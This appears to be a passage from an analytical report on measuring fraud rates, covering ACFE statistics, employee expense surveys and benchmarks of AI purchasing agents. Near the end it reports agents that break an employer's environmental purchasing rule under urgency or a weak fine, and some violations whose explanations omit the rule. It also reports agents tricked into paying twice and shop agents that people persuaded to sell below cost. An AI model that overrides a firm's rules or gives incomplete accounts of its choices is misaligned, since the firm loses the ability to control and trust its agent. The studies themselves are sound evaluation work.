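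Fewer than 1% of examiners named the lack of a reporting mechanism as the main weakness, although 27% of the victims had no hotline. Examiners may think of a hotline as a way to discover fraud rather than prevent it, and the question allows only one answer. Still, the figure is strikingly low for something ACFE recommends so strongly.

The answers call for different remedies. If a clerk can add a supplier and pay its invoices alone, the firm can require a second person to take part. If a director orders the accounts department to skip that step, the firm already has the rule and needs someone who can refuse the order.

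Among the organisations that changed their controls after the fraud, 37% introduced management review and 40% modified the reviews they already had. Similarly, 36% introduced data monitoring and 30% modified their existing monitoring. Among examiners, 38% expected the changes to be extremely effective at preventing future frauds and 60% expected them to be somewhat effective. These are predictions, often by people who work for the organisation and may have recommended the changes themselves. ACFE doesn't report whether the predictions came true.

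### How far firms use AI to look for fraud

A survey of 713 anti-fraud professionals by ACFE and the software company SAS found that 25% of organisations now use AI or machine learning in their anti-fraud programs, up from 18% in 2024 (SAS, *Global survey finds organizations under-equipped as AI-charged threats escalate across industries*, press release, 2026). It also found that 16% use generative AI and 8% use AI agents, and another 31% expect to deploy agents by 2028.

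These figures probably overstate how often AI checks employees' claims and invoices. The survey covers anti-fraud work in general, and 23% of respondents work in banking and financial services, where much of that work concerns fraud by outsiders. Firms that employ anti-fraud professionals are also likely to be ahead of other firms in adopting AI. SAS sells fraud detection software, so it has an interest in making other firms think they are behind.

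Much of the data monitoring in ACFE's cases must therefore be simpler, such as a rule that flags two claims with the same date and amount. Automated monitoring uncovered 3% of the frauds in both the 2024 and the 2026 editions. The latest cases closed by September 2025, so that figure is weak evidence about the newest systems.

Alerts can also be hard to explain. In SAS's release, 82% of respondents say explainability is important, but only 6% feel completely confident that they could explain how their models reach decisions about fraud. A firm that wants to dismiss an employee over a flagged claim will need a better reason than a high score. For the restaurants, NCR designed its software to report only thefts so obvious that a server could hardly defend them, so it missed a great deal. The thefts it reported averaged $108 a week per restaurant, and managers believed the real losses were considerably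 larger.

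## Why the case figures are not rates of misuse

ACFE found that 13% of the fraud cases that examiners investigated and reported involved expense reimbursement fraud. A firm deciding how closely to check its expense claims can't tell from this figure what share of them are false. Calculating that share would require the total number of claims employees filed, including honest ones, which ACFE doesn't collect. The same limit applies to the 21% of cases with billing fraud and the 45% with corruption.

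Suppose employees file *N* expense claims, and a fraction *f* of them are false. Firms discover a fraction *d* of the false claims, and examiners report a fraction *s* of those discoveries to ACFE. Then

reported false claims = *N* × *f* × *d* × *s*

If ACFE heard of 300 false claims out of 10 million, that could be because 0.3% of all claims were false, firms discovered a tenth of those, and examiners reported a tenth of the discoveries. The count would also be 300 if 6% were false, firms discovered 1% of those, and examiners reported 5% of the discoveries. The real calculation is messier, because ACFE counts schemes, each of which may contain dozens of false claims. The share of discovered fraud that examiners report must be small, because few examiners respond and each reports only their largest case.

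The 13% also depends on how much other fraud there is. If firms stopped billing schemes, expense fraud would make up a larger share of cases even if employees padded no more claims than before.

A group can look worse once its size is taken into account. ACFE notes that owners and executives committed "only" 16% of the reported frauds, compared with 41% for ordinary employees, but there are few executives. If they made up 3% of staff and ordinary employees 85%, an executive would be about eleven times as likely as an employee to appear in the data. Even that ratio wouldn't compare rates of offending, since a firm is more likely to call in an examiner over a loss of $475,000 than one of $50,000.

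Tests of AI agents usually count failures per task attempted, so comparing their error rates with ACFE's 13% makes no sense either.

### Where the 5% comes from

ACFE's estimate that organisations lose 5% of revenue to fraud each year is the median of examiners' opinions, although it looks like a rate. In the 2018 edition, ACFE explained that it had asked examiners what percentage of revenue they believed a typical organisation loses, based on their professional experience. The Journal of Accountancy, reporting on the 2014 edition, described the question as covering all types of fraud, so the 5% isn't limited to what employees take.

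ACFE then multiplies the 5% by gross world product, the value of everything the world produces in a year. In 2024 that was $110.98 trillion, and 5% of it is $5.55 trillion, which the 2026 edition reports as "more than $5.5 trillion". Examiners also answered 5% in 2014, when the latest figure for world product was $73.87 trillion, which gives about $3.7 trillion. The total has grown by half since then only because world product has. As long as examiners keep answering 5%, the total will follow world product, whether fraud rises or falls.

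The multiplication also mixes revenue with world product, which is a different quantity. If a mill sells flour to a bakery for $1 and the bakery sells the bread for $3, their combined revenue is $4, but they have added only $3 to world product, because the price of the bread already includes the flour. Five per cent of all revenue would therefore be more than 5% of world product. But world product also includes things no organisation sells, such as the rental value of homes people own and live in.

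ACFE acknowledges that the 5% figure is "only a general estimate based on the opinions of the CFEs". It defends it by arguing that nobody knows how much fraud goes undetected, that managers and regulators still need some idea of the scale, and that the estimate draws on more than 2,000 experts who have together investigated hundreds of thousands of frauds.

Examiners have real experience of fraud, but it comes from the firms that call them in. They seldom learn what an ordinary firm loses in an ordinary year, so they have to guess. Many have probably also read the previous edition, so the published 5% may influence their next answers. The median estimate was 5% in 2014, 2018 and 2026, while the median loss per case rose and fell considerably.

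A survey of listed US companies by ACFE and the Anti-Fraud Collaboration found much lower known losses from all forms of fraud, at 1.07% of revenue in 2023 and 1.06% in 2024. *How the Fraud Risk Landscape Is Evolving*, by the Center for Audit Quality, which represents auditors of listed companies, reports these figures as medians. The Center says the respondents could see their companies' revenue and known losses, and that the results give "a more nuanced picture" than the 5% figure. The Ohio Society of CPAs' *Fraud costs public companies an estimated 2.5% of revenue* (2025) calls the same two figures averages.

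Because known losses leave out undetected fraud, the 369 participants also estimated total losses at a typical listed company. They put these at 2.5% of revenue, which is also an opinion but is half of ACFE's usual 5%. Listed companies may have better controls than other organisations, or people who work inside companies may see less fraud than professional investigators do. Either way, the 5% depends heavily on which experts ACFE asks and which firms it asks about.

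A firm with revenue of $1 billion would lose $50 million a year if it lost 5% to fraud. Among organisations of at least that size in the 2026 edition, the mean loss per case was $1.8 million and the median was $145,000. The firm would need 28 frauds of mean size every year, or 345 of median size, to lose $50 million, even though these figures come from examiners' largest cases. Fraud by outsiders could account for some of the loss, so 5% isn't impossible, but it looks high for an ordinary firm.

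Others tend to repeat the number without its caveats. *Combatting fraud*, from the accountants' professional body ACCA, puts the loss at "more than 5%", citing ACFE. Whatever the right figure is, a firm can't use it to work out how much its employees pad their expenses. If expense claims amount to 1% of revenue and a tenth of the amount claimed is false, the loss is 0.1% of revenue.

### Does training double the number of tips?

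Missing denominators can also distort advice about controls. In the 2026 edition, 71% of the employees whose tips uncovered a fraud had received fraud awareness training and 29% had not. ACFE concludes that employees were more than twice as likely to submit such a tip if their organisation provided training, apparently by dividing 71 by 29 to get 2.4, without accounting for how many employees overall had been trained.

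But 67% of the organisations in the study provided this training. Most whistleblowers would have had it even if it made no difference. Employees' tips uncovered about 24% of all frauds, so 1,000 typical cases would look like this:

| | Training | No training |
|---|---|---|
| Cases | 670 | 330 |
| Frauds uncovered by an employee's tip | 170 | 70 |
| Tips per 100 cases | 25 | 21 |

The ratio is 1.2, not 2.4.

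Even that is uncertain. The study includes roughly 570 employee tips, so sampling error alone could move the 71% by nearly four points either way, which is about the gap between 71% and 67%. The two percentages also may not measure quite the same thing, because a firm can offer training that some employees never attend.

ACFE's claim is also about employees, but the table counts cases. Among organisations with at least 100 employees, 77% provided training, compared with 25% of smaller ones. Because large organisations employ more people, the share of employees with access to training is probably above 67%. If it were 75%, employees with training would be about 0.8 times as likely as the others to submit a tip. Large organisations may have more employees for every fraud, so this result wouldn't show that training discourages tips.

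### Red flags and honest employees

ACFE asks examiners whether the perpetrator displayed any of 20 behavioural traits, such as living beyond their means, having financial difficulties or getting divorced. Examiners reported at least one of these "red flags" in 84% of cases. The survey doesn't cover employees who didn't commit fraud, many of whom also have money trouble.

Suppose a firm has 10,000 employees, 1% of them are committing fraud, and 30% of the honest employees also show at least one red flag. Both percentages are assumptions, since ACFE supplies neither.

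| | Red flag | No red flag | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offenders | 84 | 16 | 100 |
| Honest employees | 2,970 | 6,930 | 9,900 |
| Total | 3,054 | 6,946 | 10,000 |

If the firm investigated everyone with a red flag, 84 of the 3,054 people would be offenders, or 2.8%. The other 2,970 would be innocent. The general formula is Bayes' theorem:

P(offender | flag) = (0.84 × 0.01) ÷ (0.84 × 0.01 + 0.30 × 0.99) = 0.028

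The flag is of some use in this example, because it raises the chance that someone is an offender from 1% to 2.8%. But that result depends on 30% of honest employees having a flag. If 60% had one, the chance would be 1.4%, and if 84% did, it would stay at 1%.

Hindsight probably inflates the 84% figure. Once an examiner knows that a purchasing employee took kickbacks, the employee's new car looks like evidence, but nobody remembers the honest colleague who bought the same model.

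ACFE also counts flags related to the perpetrator's job, such as a poor performance evaluation, which 12% of perpetrators had received before or during the fraud. If a firm gives one in eight of its staff a poor evaluation, the rate among all its employees is about the same as the rate among perpetrators.

Perpetrators had an unusually close association with a vendor or customer in 29% of corruption cases, compared with 17% of all cases. This suggests that the trait is linked to corruption in particular, as we'd expect if someone is paying kickbacks. But the comparison doesn't show how many honest buyers are also close to their suppliers, which is often part of the job.

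ACFE could improve its evidence fairly easily by asking examiners to complete the same checklist for a randomly chosen colleague of the perpetrator. This would provide a comparison group, although hindsight would still be a problem.

### Checking payments at random

The most direct way to find out how many payments are false is to check a random sample. Suppose a firm randomly selects 1,000 of last year's expense claims, worth $200,000 in total, and confirms each with the hotel, the card issuer or the client. It finds 30 incorrect claims and $5,000 in overpayments. The firm can then estimate that 3% of all claims are wrong, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 2% to 4%, and that 2.5% of the money is lost. Because the firm checks claims whether or not anyone suspects them, the estimate includes frauds that would otherwise have stayed hidden, provided the checks are good enough to find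 them.

*Measuring the cost of fraud* (Button, Gee and Brooks, 2012) collected 132 exercises of this kind from nine countries. It included only exercises that used a statistically valid sample, looked for evidence of fraud, error or correctness in every case, had a measurable level of confidence and accuracy, and had been externally validated. On average, organisations lost 5.40% when they first measured and 4.61% when they last did, a fall of just under 15%.

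Button and colleagues argue that regular measurement gives organisations an incentive to reduce their losses. That may well be true, but the organisations that measured repeatedly may already have been the most determined to cut losses. Chance could also play a part if organisations were more likely to measure again after an unusually bad first result.

The 5.40% is close to ACFE's 5% but doesn't confirm it, for two reasons. First, it combines fraud with honest mistakes, such as a clerk accidentally paying the wrong amount. Second, the vast majority of the data comes from large public-sector organisations, whose payments may include benefits and medical claims. False claims for these come mostly from outsiders, not employees.

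Gee and Button continued this work in a series of reports that accountancy firms published, including *The Financial Cost of Fraud 2015* for PKF Littlejohn. Crowe's *The Financial Cost of Fraud 2017* reported average losses of 5.85% of expenditure over 19 years, with more than two thirds of the exercises finding losses above 3%. Gee, then head of Crowe's forensic and counter-fraud services, wrote that it would take "a brave Chief Executive or Director of Finance" to argue that their own organisation lost less. If the later exercises resemble the original 132, however, the finance director of a furniture maker could reasonably say that his payments are different. By 2019 the series included 690 exercises, according to Crowe's *Fraud costs the global economy over US$5 trillion* (2019).

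*Reactive firms are victim to rocketing cost of financial fraud* (2021), from the British accountancy body ICAEW, gives the average loss as 8.58%, up 88% since 2007. The 2017 report gave a rise of 28% since the same year, and both figures imply a starting point of about 4.6%. If 8.58% were also an average over the whole period, with each year counting equally, losses in the four years after 2017 would have had to average more than 20%. It is more likely that the newer figure covers only recent years or that the mix of exercises changed. The 88% rise is therefore poor evidence that fraud itself nearly doubled.

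Other British estimates are not fully independent of Button and Gee's work. Button and Gee co-wrote the *Annual Fraud Indicator 2023* (Robinson, Tickner and colleagues, 2023), and Button peer-reviewed the Home Office's *Economic and social cost of fraud 2023 to 2024*, which now includes fraud against businesses as well as individuals. Both reports estimate what fraud costs the country and do not measure how often employees commit it.

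### What employees admit

In surveys of employees, the answers at least come from the people who file the claims. Perk's *1 in 5 employees regularly misrepresent expenses* (2026) reports an April 2026 online survey of 8,000 people in the United States and four European countries. All of them travelled for work at least twice a year and worked for companies with 250 or more employees. One in five said they regularly misrepresented their expenses, and 8% said they had used AI to fake receipts.

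Other surveys have produced very different figures. Emburse, another company that sells expense software, surveyed 2,000 workers in the United States and Britain. The headline figure in CPA Practice Advisor's *Report Suggests 40% of Workers Have Used AI* is five times Perk's figure for fake receipts. For Britain alone, Emburse's *Over a Quarter of UK Employees Admit to Using AI* gives 29%, which includes people who manipulated a receipt as well as those who generated one. In the American results, 27% admitted passing off personal purchases as business expenses because of their financial circumstances. In a 2015 survey by the expense software company webexpenses, 85% of British workers admitted to a "dodgy" claim in the previous year, according to Bdaily's *UK employees stretching the truth with expenses claims* (2015).

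The wording of the questions must explain much of the difference, because employees can't have become four times more honest between 2015 and 2026 while image generators made forgery easier. "Dodgy" could include rounding 18 miles up to 20, and someone who does that once a year wouldn't say they "regularly" misrepresent their expenses. Some questions also group people who did something with people who only considered it. According to Emburse's British release, 40% had either submitted personal purchases as business expenses or considered it. All three companies sell expense-management software, so they benefit from high numbers. Respondents may bias the numbers downward, since some will deny a fraud even in an anonymous survey.

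None of these percentages is a share of claims. Suppose 1,000 business travellers each file 20 claims a year, and 200 of them regularly misrepresent their expenses, as in Perk's survey. If those 200 falsify one in ten of their claims, 2% of all claims are false, and if they falsify half, 10% of all claims are false.

The webexpenses survey gives slightly more information about frequency, because 5% of workers said they over-claimed every time. Among 1,000 workers with the same 20 claims each, those 50 people would file 1,000 false claims, and the other 800 who admitted to a dodgy claim would file at least one each. That makes at least 1,800 out of 20,000 claims, or 9%. But the definition of "dodgy" is so loose that many of these may be too trivial for any firm to pursue.

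Perk also gives a total value for misrepresented expenses, but bases it on the mean of respondents' own estimates, and a few very high answers can inflate that mean.

### What firms report

Surveys of firms, such as those by the accountancy firm PwC, measure the share of firms that report having recently experienced fraud. This rate is per firm rather than per employee, and a large firm has far more employees who might steal than a small one.

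Suppose one employee in 1,000 commits a fraud each year that the employer discovers, and employees act independently. The probability that a firm with *n* employees discovers at least one fraud is

1 − 0.999ⁿ

If each employee has a 0.1% chance of committing fraud in a given year, the chance that a firm has at least one case is about 10% with 100 employees, 63% with 1,000, and almost 100% with 10,000. A survey with many large firms would therefore find that most had experienced fraud, even though 99.9% of employees had done nothing wrong that year. Respondents can report only the frauds their firm knows about, so a firm with no auditors may look cleaner than one with a good audit department.

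### How much fraud stays hidden?

*How pervasive is corporate fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2023) uses the collapse of the auditor Arthur Andersen to estimate *d*, the share of frauds that come to light. Andersen audited about a fifth of large listed companies in the United States until the scandal at Enron, one of its clients, broke in late 2001. Its other clients then came under suspicion. They had to find new auditors, and journalists and short sellers (investors who profit when a share price falls) searched for similar frauds.

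The researchers compared how often fraud came to light at Andersen's former clients and at other companies. They counted only frauds that began before the end of November 2001, too early for the extra scrutiny of Andersen's former clients to have deterred them. Suppose investigators expose fraud at 3% of Andersen's former clients and 1% of other companies. Even intense scrutiny probably misses some fraud, so if both groups were equally dishonest, at least 3% of the other companies had also committed fraud, and at most a third of those frauds had come to light.

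Once *d* is known, the true rate follows from the rate of detected fraud:

P(fraud) = P(fraud and caught) ÷ P(caught | fraud)

Estimates of *d* range from 0.29 for securities fraud that auditors exposed to 0.52 for cases in which the American securities regulator took enforcement action. The researchers' best estimate is 0.33 (95% confidence interval: 0.24 to 0.45). They conclude that 10% of large listed companies commit securities fraud in an average year (interval: 7% to 14%).

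The method assumes that Andersen's clients were no more dishonest than other companies. Dyck and colleagues cite earlier studies that found no difference in how often the two groups had to correct their accounts. But the securities cases are all alleged frauds that the companies settled out of court, and suspicion of former Andersen clients may have made lawyers quicker to sue them over weak evidence. In that case, the true *d* would be higher than the estimate.

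Multiplying ACFE's 306 expense cases by three would not give a reliable total, because the one third comes from a study of companies with more than $750 million in assets whose managers misled investors. That conduct is closest to ACFE's category of financial statement fraud. Short sellers don't look for false expense claims, but a clerk may check every claim, so *d* could be much lower or higher for expense fraud. Even if 918 were the right total, calculating a rate would still require the number of claims.

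But a large firm could borrow the idea. It could intensively audit old expense claims at some randomly chosen offices and compare the number of frauds it finds with the number already known at its other offices.

### Is there a usable range?

The sources with a denominator measure very different things:

| Source | What it measures | Population | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Button and colleagues | Money lost to fraud and error | Payments, mostly by large public bodies | 4.6–5.4% |
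| ACFE, listed companies | Known losses from all fraud | Revenue of listed companies in the United States | About 1.1% |
| Perk | People who regularly misrepresent expenses | Business travellers at firms with at least 250 employees | About 20% |
| Bdaily | People with a "dodgy" claim in the past year | British workers | 85% |
| Dyck and colleagues | Companies committing alleged securities fraud in a year | Large listed companies in the United States | 10% |

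None of the case figures gives the share of expense claims that employees falsify, or the share of purchases in which a buyer takes a kickback or has a hidden interest. The figures don't support a range for either share.

For expenses, the employee surveys suggest that some misuse is common, at least among people who travel for work, although most of it is probably too small to be any examiner's largest case. A firm can estimate its own rate from a random sample of claims. If it checks 300 thoroughly and finds none false, it can be about 95% confident that the true share of false claims is below 1%.

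There is no comparable survey of what buyers admit to in purchasing, and a random sample would help less there because the paperwork for a corrupt purchase can be entirely genuine.

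## What has been measured of AI agents that spend money

A spending agent is an AI system that can choose purchases and make payments for a firm without a person approving each one. It consists of a language model connected to software tools. Suppose the furniture maker tells one to buy printer toner for no more than $3,000. The model writes a request to search for suppliers, and the software runs the search and returns the results as text. The model then requests quotes, compares them with list prices and the firm's purchasing rules, and picks a supplier. To pay, it writes a request with an amount and a payee, and the payment software sends the money. When the toner arrives, the agent should check the delivery and record the expense.

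The agent can make a mistake at any of these steps. It might accept a quote above the supplier's list price, pay a company with a similar name, or pay the same invoice twice because it can no longer see the first payment. Payment software can easily block a payment of more than $3,000, but it may not detect that the firm bought the same toner last week.

Researchers who test an agent write the tasks themselves, so they know how many it attempted, which sellers were dishonest and where the money went. In the formula from the previous section, they know *N*, and *d* and *s* are close to 1, so they can find the error rate *f* by dividing the number of errors by the number of tasks, which ACFE can't do for employees. However, the test tasks may not resemble the purchases a firm makes.

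### Buying data from honest and dishonest sellers

Chen, Hsieh and Fu (2026), in *Agent Money Benchmark*, gave 12 models the same 80 payment tasks, once each. In one task, the agent had to value three companies and settle some trades, buying the data it needed on a budget of 2.4 cents. The researchers simulated the sellers, but the agents paid real money in a digital currency worth a dollar a unit. In 26 of the tasks, the main challenge was a dishonest seller, who might quote more than the listed price or ask to be paid twice for the same purchase. A program compared each payment with the seller's quote, the delivery and the agent's expense report.

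| Model | Tasks passed (of 80) | Tasks with a payment or budget error | Adversarial tasks passed (of 26) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 79 | 0 | 26 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 79 | 0 | 25 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 79 | 0 | 25 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 78 | 0 | 26 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 78 | 0 | 25 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 72 | 4 | 20 |
| Beam 1.0 | 61 | 10 | 16 |
| GLM 5.3 | 60 | 19 | 12 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 58 | 12 | 7 |
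| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 56 | 20 | 12 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 49 | 28 | 9 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 36 | 26 | 2 |

Across all models, 119 of the 960 attempts (12%) contained a payment or budget error, but the rate varied too much between models for the average to help a firm choose one. Five models made no such errors, while DeepSeek V4 Pro made them in 35% of its tasks. A model with no errors in the third column may still have been cheated by a seller. Claude Fable 5.2 and Gemini 4 Argon each accepted one wrong delivery, which the researchers count as a scam but not as a payment error.

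The most effective trap was a request to pay again. Agents paid in 52 of 108 such cases, compared with 60 of 343 cases in which a seller quoted more than its list price. Claude Opus 5.5 refused all nine requests, and Claude Sonnet 5.5 paid all nine. Only seven models paid twice, and if each model received nine requests, those seven did so more than 80% of the time. Most models therefore seem to check their earlier purchases either reliably or hardly ever, and a firm could find out which with a few tests.

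Agents that failed a task didn't always spend more than agents that passed it. In the valuation task, Opus 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5 had each spent 1.2 cents when a seller asked for another 0.1 cents for a filing they had already paid for. Opus refused and bought the filing from another seller for 1 cent, which brought its total to 2.2 cents. Sonnet paid the 0.1 cents and failed the task for doing so, although it spent only 1.3 cents in total. Failing Sonnet is reasonable, because the same habit would be expensive with a $40,000 invoice. But scoring tasks this way means that the benchmark's error rate can't be converted into a share of money lost.

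Chen and colleagues also estimate that the models waste between $21.0 and $70.8 of every $100. The estimate also covers 76 research questions, includes the cost of running the model, and counts 20% of an answer's cost as wasted if the answer scores 80 out of 100, so it does not just measure money lost to dishonest sellers. For Claude Fable 5.2, which has the lowest figure, more than $19 of the $21 is the cost of running the model on research questions that it answered imperfectly.

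On the research questions, an agent could pay correctly and still get nothing useful. Chen and colleagues asked the models to find an investment that met certain requirements. GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6 Luna each paid a total of 3 cents for three web searches. Sol's answer scored 100, while Luna reported that no such investment existed and scored zero.

The researchers work for BlockRun, which operates the gateway that connected the agents to the models. BlockRun probably benefits if firms let agents spend money, but the results do little to encourage that, since five of the 12 models failed at least a quarter of the tasks.

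### What zero errors in 80 tasks allows

A model that makes no payment or budget errors in 80 tasks could still have made one in the 81st. Suppose its true error rate is *p* and the tasks are independent. The probability of no errors in 80 tasks is then (1 − *p*)⁸⁰. The highest error rate we can't rule out with 95% confidence is the one at which this probability equals 5%:

(1 − *p*)⁸⁰ = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/80) ≈ 3.7%

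One in 20 models with a true error rate of 3.7% would make no errors on the test. A firm that gave such a model 10,000 similar tasks should expect about 370 errors.

| Tasks without an error | Highest error rate compatible with the result |
|---|---|
| 80 | 3.7% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% |
| 2,995 | 0.1% |

To support a claim that a model's error rate is below one in 1,000, testers would need it to complete about 3,000 tasks without an error, 37 times as many as the benchmark contains. If it made one error, they would need about 4,740 tasks in total.

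The three models that passed 79 tasks cost between $0.28 and $1.43 per payment task, so running 3,000 tasks would cost only about $850 to $4,300. Writing 3,000 tasks that differ in ways that matter would be much harder. Repeating the same 80 tasks 38 times would show how consistently the model handles them, but not how it responds to a trick that none of them includes.

If all 12 models had an error rate of 3.7%, the chance of five or more clean results would be about 1 in 5,000. At least some of the five models with clean results therefore almost certainly have a lower error rate, but the test is too short to show how much lower.

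The 3.7% limit may be too high for ordinary purchases, because a third of the tasks centred on a dishonest seller, and few firms meet dishonest sellers that often. A task can also include a dozen payments, so the error rate per payment should be lower. But real sellers can keep trying new tricks until one works, and then use it on every firm with the same agent.

### A simulated year of buying stock

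An agent that buys stock for a shop has to deal with the same suppliers for months. *E-Commerce Bench* (Fan, Shen and colleagues, 2026) had 18 models run online shops for a simulated year, five times each, starting with ¥100,000. The agents chose what to sell, negotiated with suppliers by message, set prices and shipped orders. Most of the researchers work for Alibaba, whose Qwen models were among the 18.

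Of the 576 suppliers, 152 were fraudulent. Some overcharged, and their lowest acceptable price was up to 1.5 times an honest supplier's. Others agreed to a normal price and then sent defective goods or only 60% to 70% of the quantity ordered.

Every model sent some money to fraudulent suppliers. The share ranged from 0.12% of spending for Claude Opus 4.7 to 20.11% for Qwen3.5-Plus, and the median model sent about 9%. An agent that spread its orders evenly over all suppliers would have sent about 26%.

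These shares are larger than the losses, because the fraudulent suppliers usually delivered something. A supplier that delivers 65% of the goods or charges 1.5 times the honest price takes about a third of the money for nothing. If a third is typical, a model that sends 20% of its spending to fraudulent suppliers loses about 7% of what it spends.

GPT-5.6 Sol made money even though it sent 18.48% of its spending to fraudulent suppliers, the third-highest share. It finished with ¥1.43 million on average, far more than any other model. The agents' goal was to end the year with as much money as possible, so avoiding fraud mattered only if it affected profit. A firm that judged its agent by profit alone could miss fairly expensive fraud.

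The 160-fold range probably exaggerates the lasting differences between models. For 15 of the 18, the standard deviation across the five runs was larger than the mean, because a few big orders determined the result. GLM 5.2 was ranked under two settings, and sent 1.99% of its spending to fraudulent suppliers under one and 19.68% under the other. The setting may matter, but chance could easily account for much of that gap.

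It is also unclear whether the best models recognised fraud. All of them contacted fraudulent suppliers about as often as we'd expect from the supplier list, but they differed in how often they then bought. GPT-5.6 Sol placed an order after 31.7% of these contacts, and Claude Opus 4.7 after 4.0%. In the simulation, fraudulent suppliers lower their prices more slowly than honest ones, so an agent that insists on a low price will tend to drop the fraudulent ones even if it suspects nothing. The results fit this explanation, since the three models that negotiated the best prices are among the four that sent the least money to fraudulent suppliers. Hard bargaining might offer much less protection in real life, where a supplier that plans to send defective goods can afford a generous discount.

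### Can software catch what an agent misses?

A firm can check payments with separate software, so it doesn't have to rely on the agent's own judgment. *Agentic Commerce Bench* (Srivastava and Paul, 2026) tested such checks on 20 kinds of fraud and misuse. Srivastava and Paul work for Gordon AI, a company in this business, and tested their own detectors. They generated artificial payment records, guided by real prices and 1,068 real payments, and set the detectors' thresholds using only honest records.

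The detectors flagged 6.5% of honest sessions, and they flagged 8 of the 20 kinds of fraud no more often than that, which is no better than chance. They caught five kinds at least 89% of the time and the other seven between 11% and 72% of the time. There were only about 30 sessions of each kind, so the margin of error is about 19 percentage points, and the detectors may also have done no better than chance on the kind they caught 11% of the time.

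Overcharging was among the hardest to catch. The dishonest sellers charged 15% to 70% more than they should have, and the detectors flagged 3% of these sessions. Because 14.6% of honest purchases also cost at least 15% more than the quoted price, the detectors had to allow increases of up to 45% to keep false alarms within their limit. In Agent Money Benchmark, overcharging was much easier to spot because an agent could compare each quote with a fixed list price, which a furniture maker buying a new roof doesn't have.

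The detectors flagged 410 of the 411 sessions in which an agent paid twice without anyone trying to cheat it, and every session in which a seller deliberately provoked repeated payments. Paying twice was one of the two most common failures in Agent Money Benchmark, so a fairly simple check outside the model could have prevented many of the failures.

Having a person review every flagged payment is impractical when payments are tiny, though it makes much more sense for purchases as large as a $3,000 toner order. The median real payment in Gordon AI's data was $0.007, and Srivastava and Paul assume that a review costs $1, or 143 times as much. They estimate that the cost of running the detectors, plus the fraud they miss, roughly equals the value of the payments when the median payment is about $0.05, and exceeds it when payments are smaller.

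### When agents break a purchasing rule

An agent may also break its employer's rules when no seller is dishonest. *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?* (Okamoto, Erol and Erol, 2026) tested 12 models as purchasing assistants at a simulated firm. The agents recommended a toner supplier but didn't pay. An environmental regulation covered purchases over $1,000, and the agents could comply by choosing one of two suppliers with an environmental certificate. The cheaper of these charged $5,200, while the cheapest supplier without a certificate charged $2,800.

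The researchers varied the wording of the rule and what they told the agents about penalties, and ran each combination 25 times. When they stated the rule as a requirement and mentioned no penalty, ten models complied in every run and the other two complied in 96% and 83% of runs. Across all 12 combinations, the models broke the rule in 10.5% to 56.5% of runs.

Mentioning a weak penalty often reduced compliance. With the rule stated as a requirement, Gemini 3 Flash complied in 100% of runs when no penalty was mentioned and in 34% when the firm faced an unlikely fine of $2,400. Breaking the rule by choosing the cheapest supplier saved a certain $2,400, which was more than the expected fine. With a large and likely fine, compliance returned to 100%. Okamoto and colleagues compare this with a study of daycare centres, where more parents picked up their children late after the centres introduced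 a fine, apparently because they saw it as a price.

Pressure from inside the firm, including a manager's permission or a board policy of cutting costs, also reduced compliance. Urgency had the most consistent effect. In one set of conditions, it reduced every model's compliance to 9% or less. An explicit instruction to obey the law whatever the user asked helped to varying degrees, but under urgency it restored only one model to full compliance.

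The rates of 10.5% to 56.5% probably overstate how often these models break a clear rule. One of the three wordings described the rule as not mandatory, and another was a neutral statement that a regulation existed. A human buyer who chose the cheap toner under the non-mandatory wording could reasonably deny breaking any rule. The results for the clear requirement are more relevant to a firm with a clearly written policy, but 25 runs without a violation are still consistent with a true rate of up to 11%, by the same calculation as before.

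In 96% of 6,743 violations, the agent mentioned the regulation in its explanation, so a person who read the explanation before approving the order would have had a good chance of noticing the problem. In the other 4%, the agent gave only reasons such as price or delivery time. Models that broke the rule less often weren't necessarily more likely to mention it when they did break it. Mistral Small was among the four most compliant models but had the highest share of violations with no mention of the rule (7.4%).

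### Shops and payment networks

Published trials of agents with real customers report profits and anecdotes, but not error rates. Anthropic's *Project Vend* describes a model that ran a small automated store in the company's San Francisco office for about a month in 2025. The agent lost money, partly because employees persuaded it to sell tungsten cubes far below cost, according to Anthropic's report on the second phase, *Project Vend* (2025). Newer models and tools later made the shop profitable, but people could still manipulate the agent, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's AI store makes money while debating eternal transcendence*. The Wall Street Journal ended its trial of a similar kiosk after three weeks, during which the agent had offered everything for free, according to Wilkins's *King Claudius*. These losses came mainly from selling too cheaply, so they show little about how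 well the agents bought.

The purchasing at Andon Market, a shop in San Francisco, is closer to what a firm might delegate. The shop's owner, Andon Labs, gave an agent called Luna $100,000 and a corporate credit card, and rented the premises for $7,500 a month, according to Observer's *Meet Luna, an A.I. Agent Managing a Brick-and-Mortar Store* (2026). Luna repeatedly ordered too many candles, according to Resident's *When AI Runs a Store and Reality Rewrites the Rules* (2026). It also told callers that it had ordered tea from a particular supplier, although the shop doesn't sell tea.

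etailment's *KI-Agentin Luna* (2026) reports that after five months, Luna had just over $60,000 left and had taken in about $20,000. That implies spending of up to $60,000. But five months' rent comes to $37,500, and running the AI cost about $20,000, which would leave only $2,500 for stock and the wages of two employees. Andon Labs must have paid some of these costs separately. Without proper accounts, it is impossible to tell how much Luna wasted on candles and how much went on the normal costs of opening a shop.

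Gordon AI's 1,068 payments come from real use, and 20.3% of them failed. But a failed payment isn't necessarily a loss, and one of the six agents made 81.6% of the payments, so the failure rate mostly reflects a single customer.

Payment networks should be able to produce better figures on fraud in purchases made by AI agents. Visa identified more than $1.4 billion in potential scam fraud in the first half of 2026, according to Nairametrics' *Visa Report* (2026), but that figure covers scams in general and isn't a rate for agents' purchases. PYMNTS's *Banks Say Consumers Unsure AI Agents Are on Their Side* (2026) reports that six banks warned in September 2026 that such purchases could increase fraud, scams and disputes, but it gives no rates. Visa and Mastercard have released products to manage the risks of AI agents and are working with Ant International on a common way to identify them,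 according to Adams's *Payment giants battle the fear factor in agentic commerce* (2026). If networks can tell which payments come from agents, they can count them, which would provide the denominator for a fraud rate.

Counting the errors would still be difficult. If an agent buys running shoes that its owner would never have chosen, the owner may dispute the charge. Wagner and Mushahwar point out in *Who Said 'Buy'?* that the outcome may depend on whether anyone can prove what the owner authorised. To measure its agent's errors, a firm would need to keep each instruction with the payment it led to.

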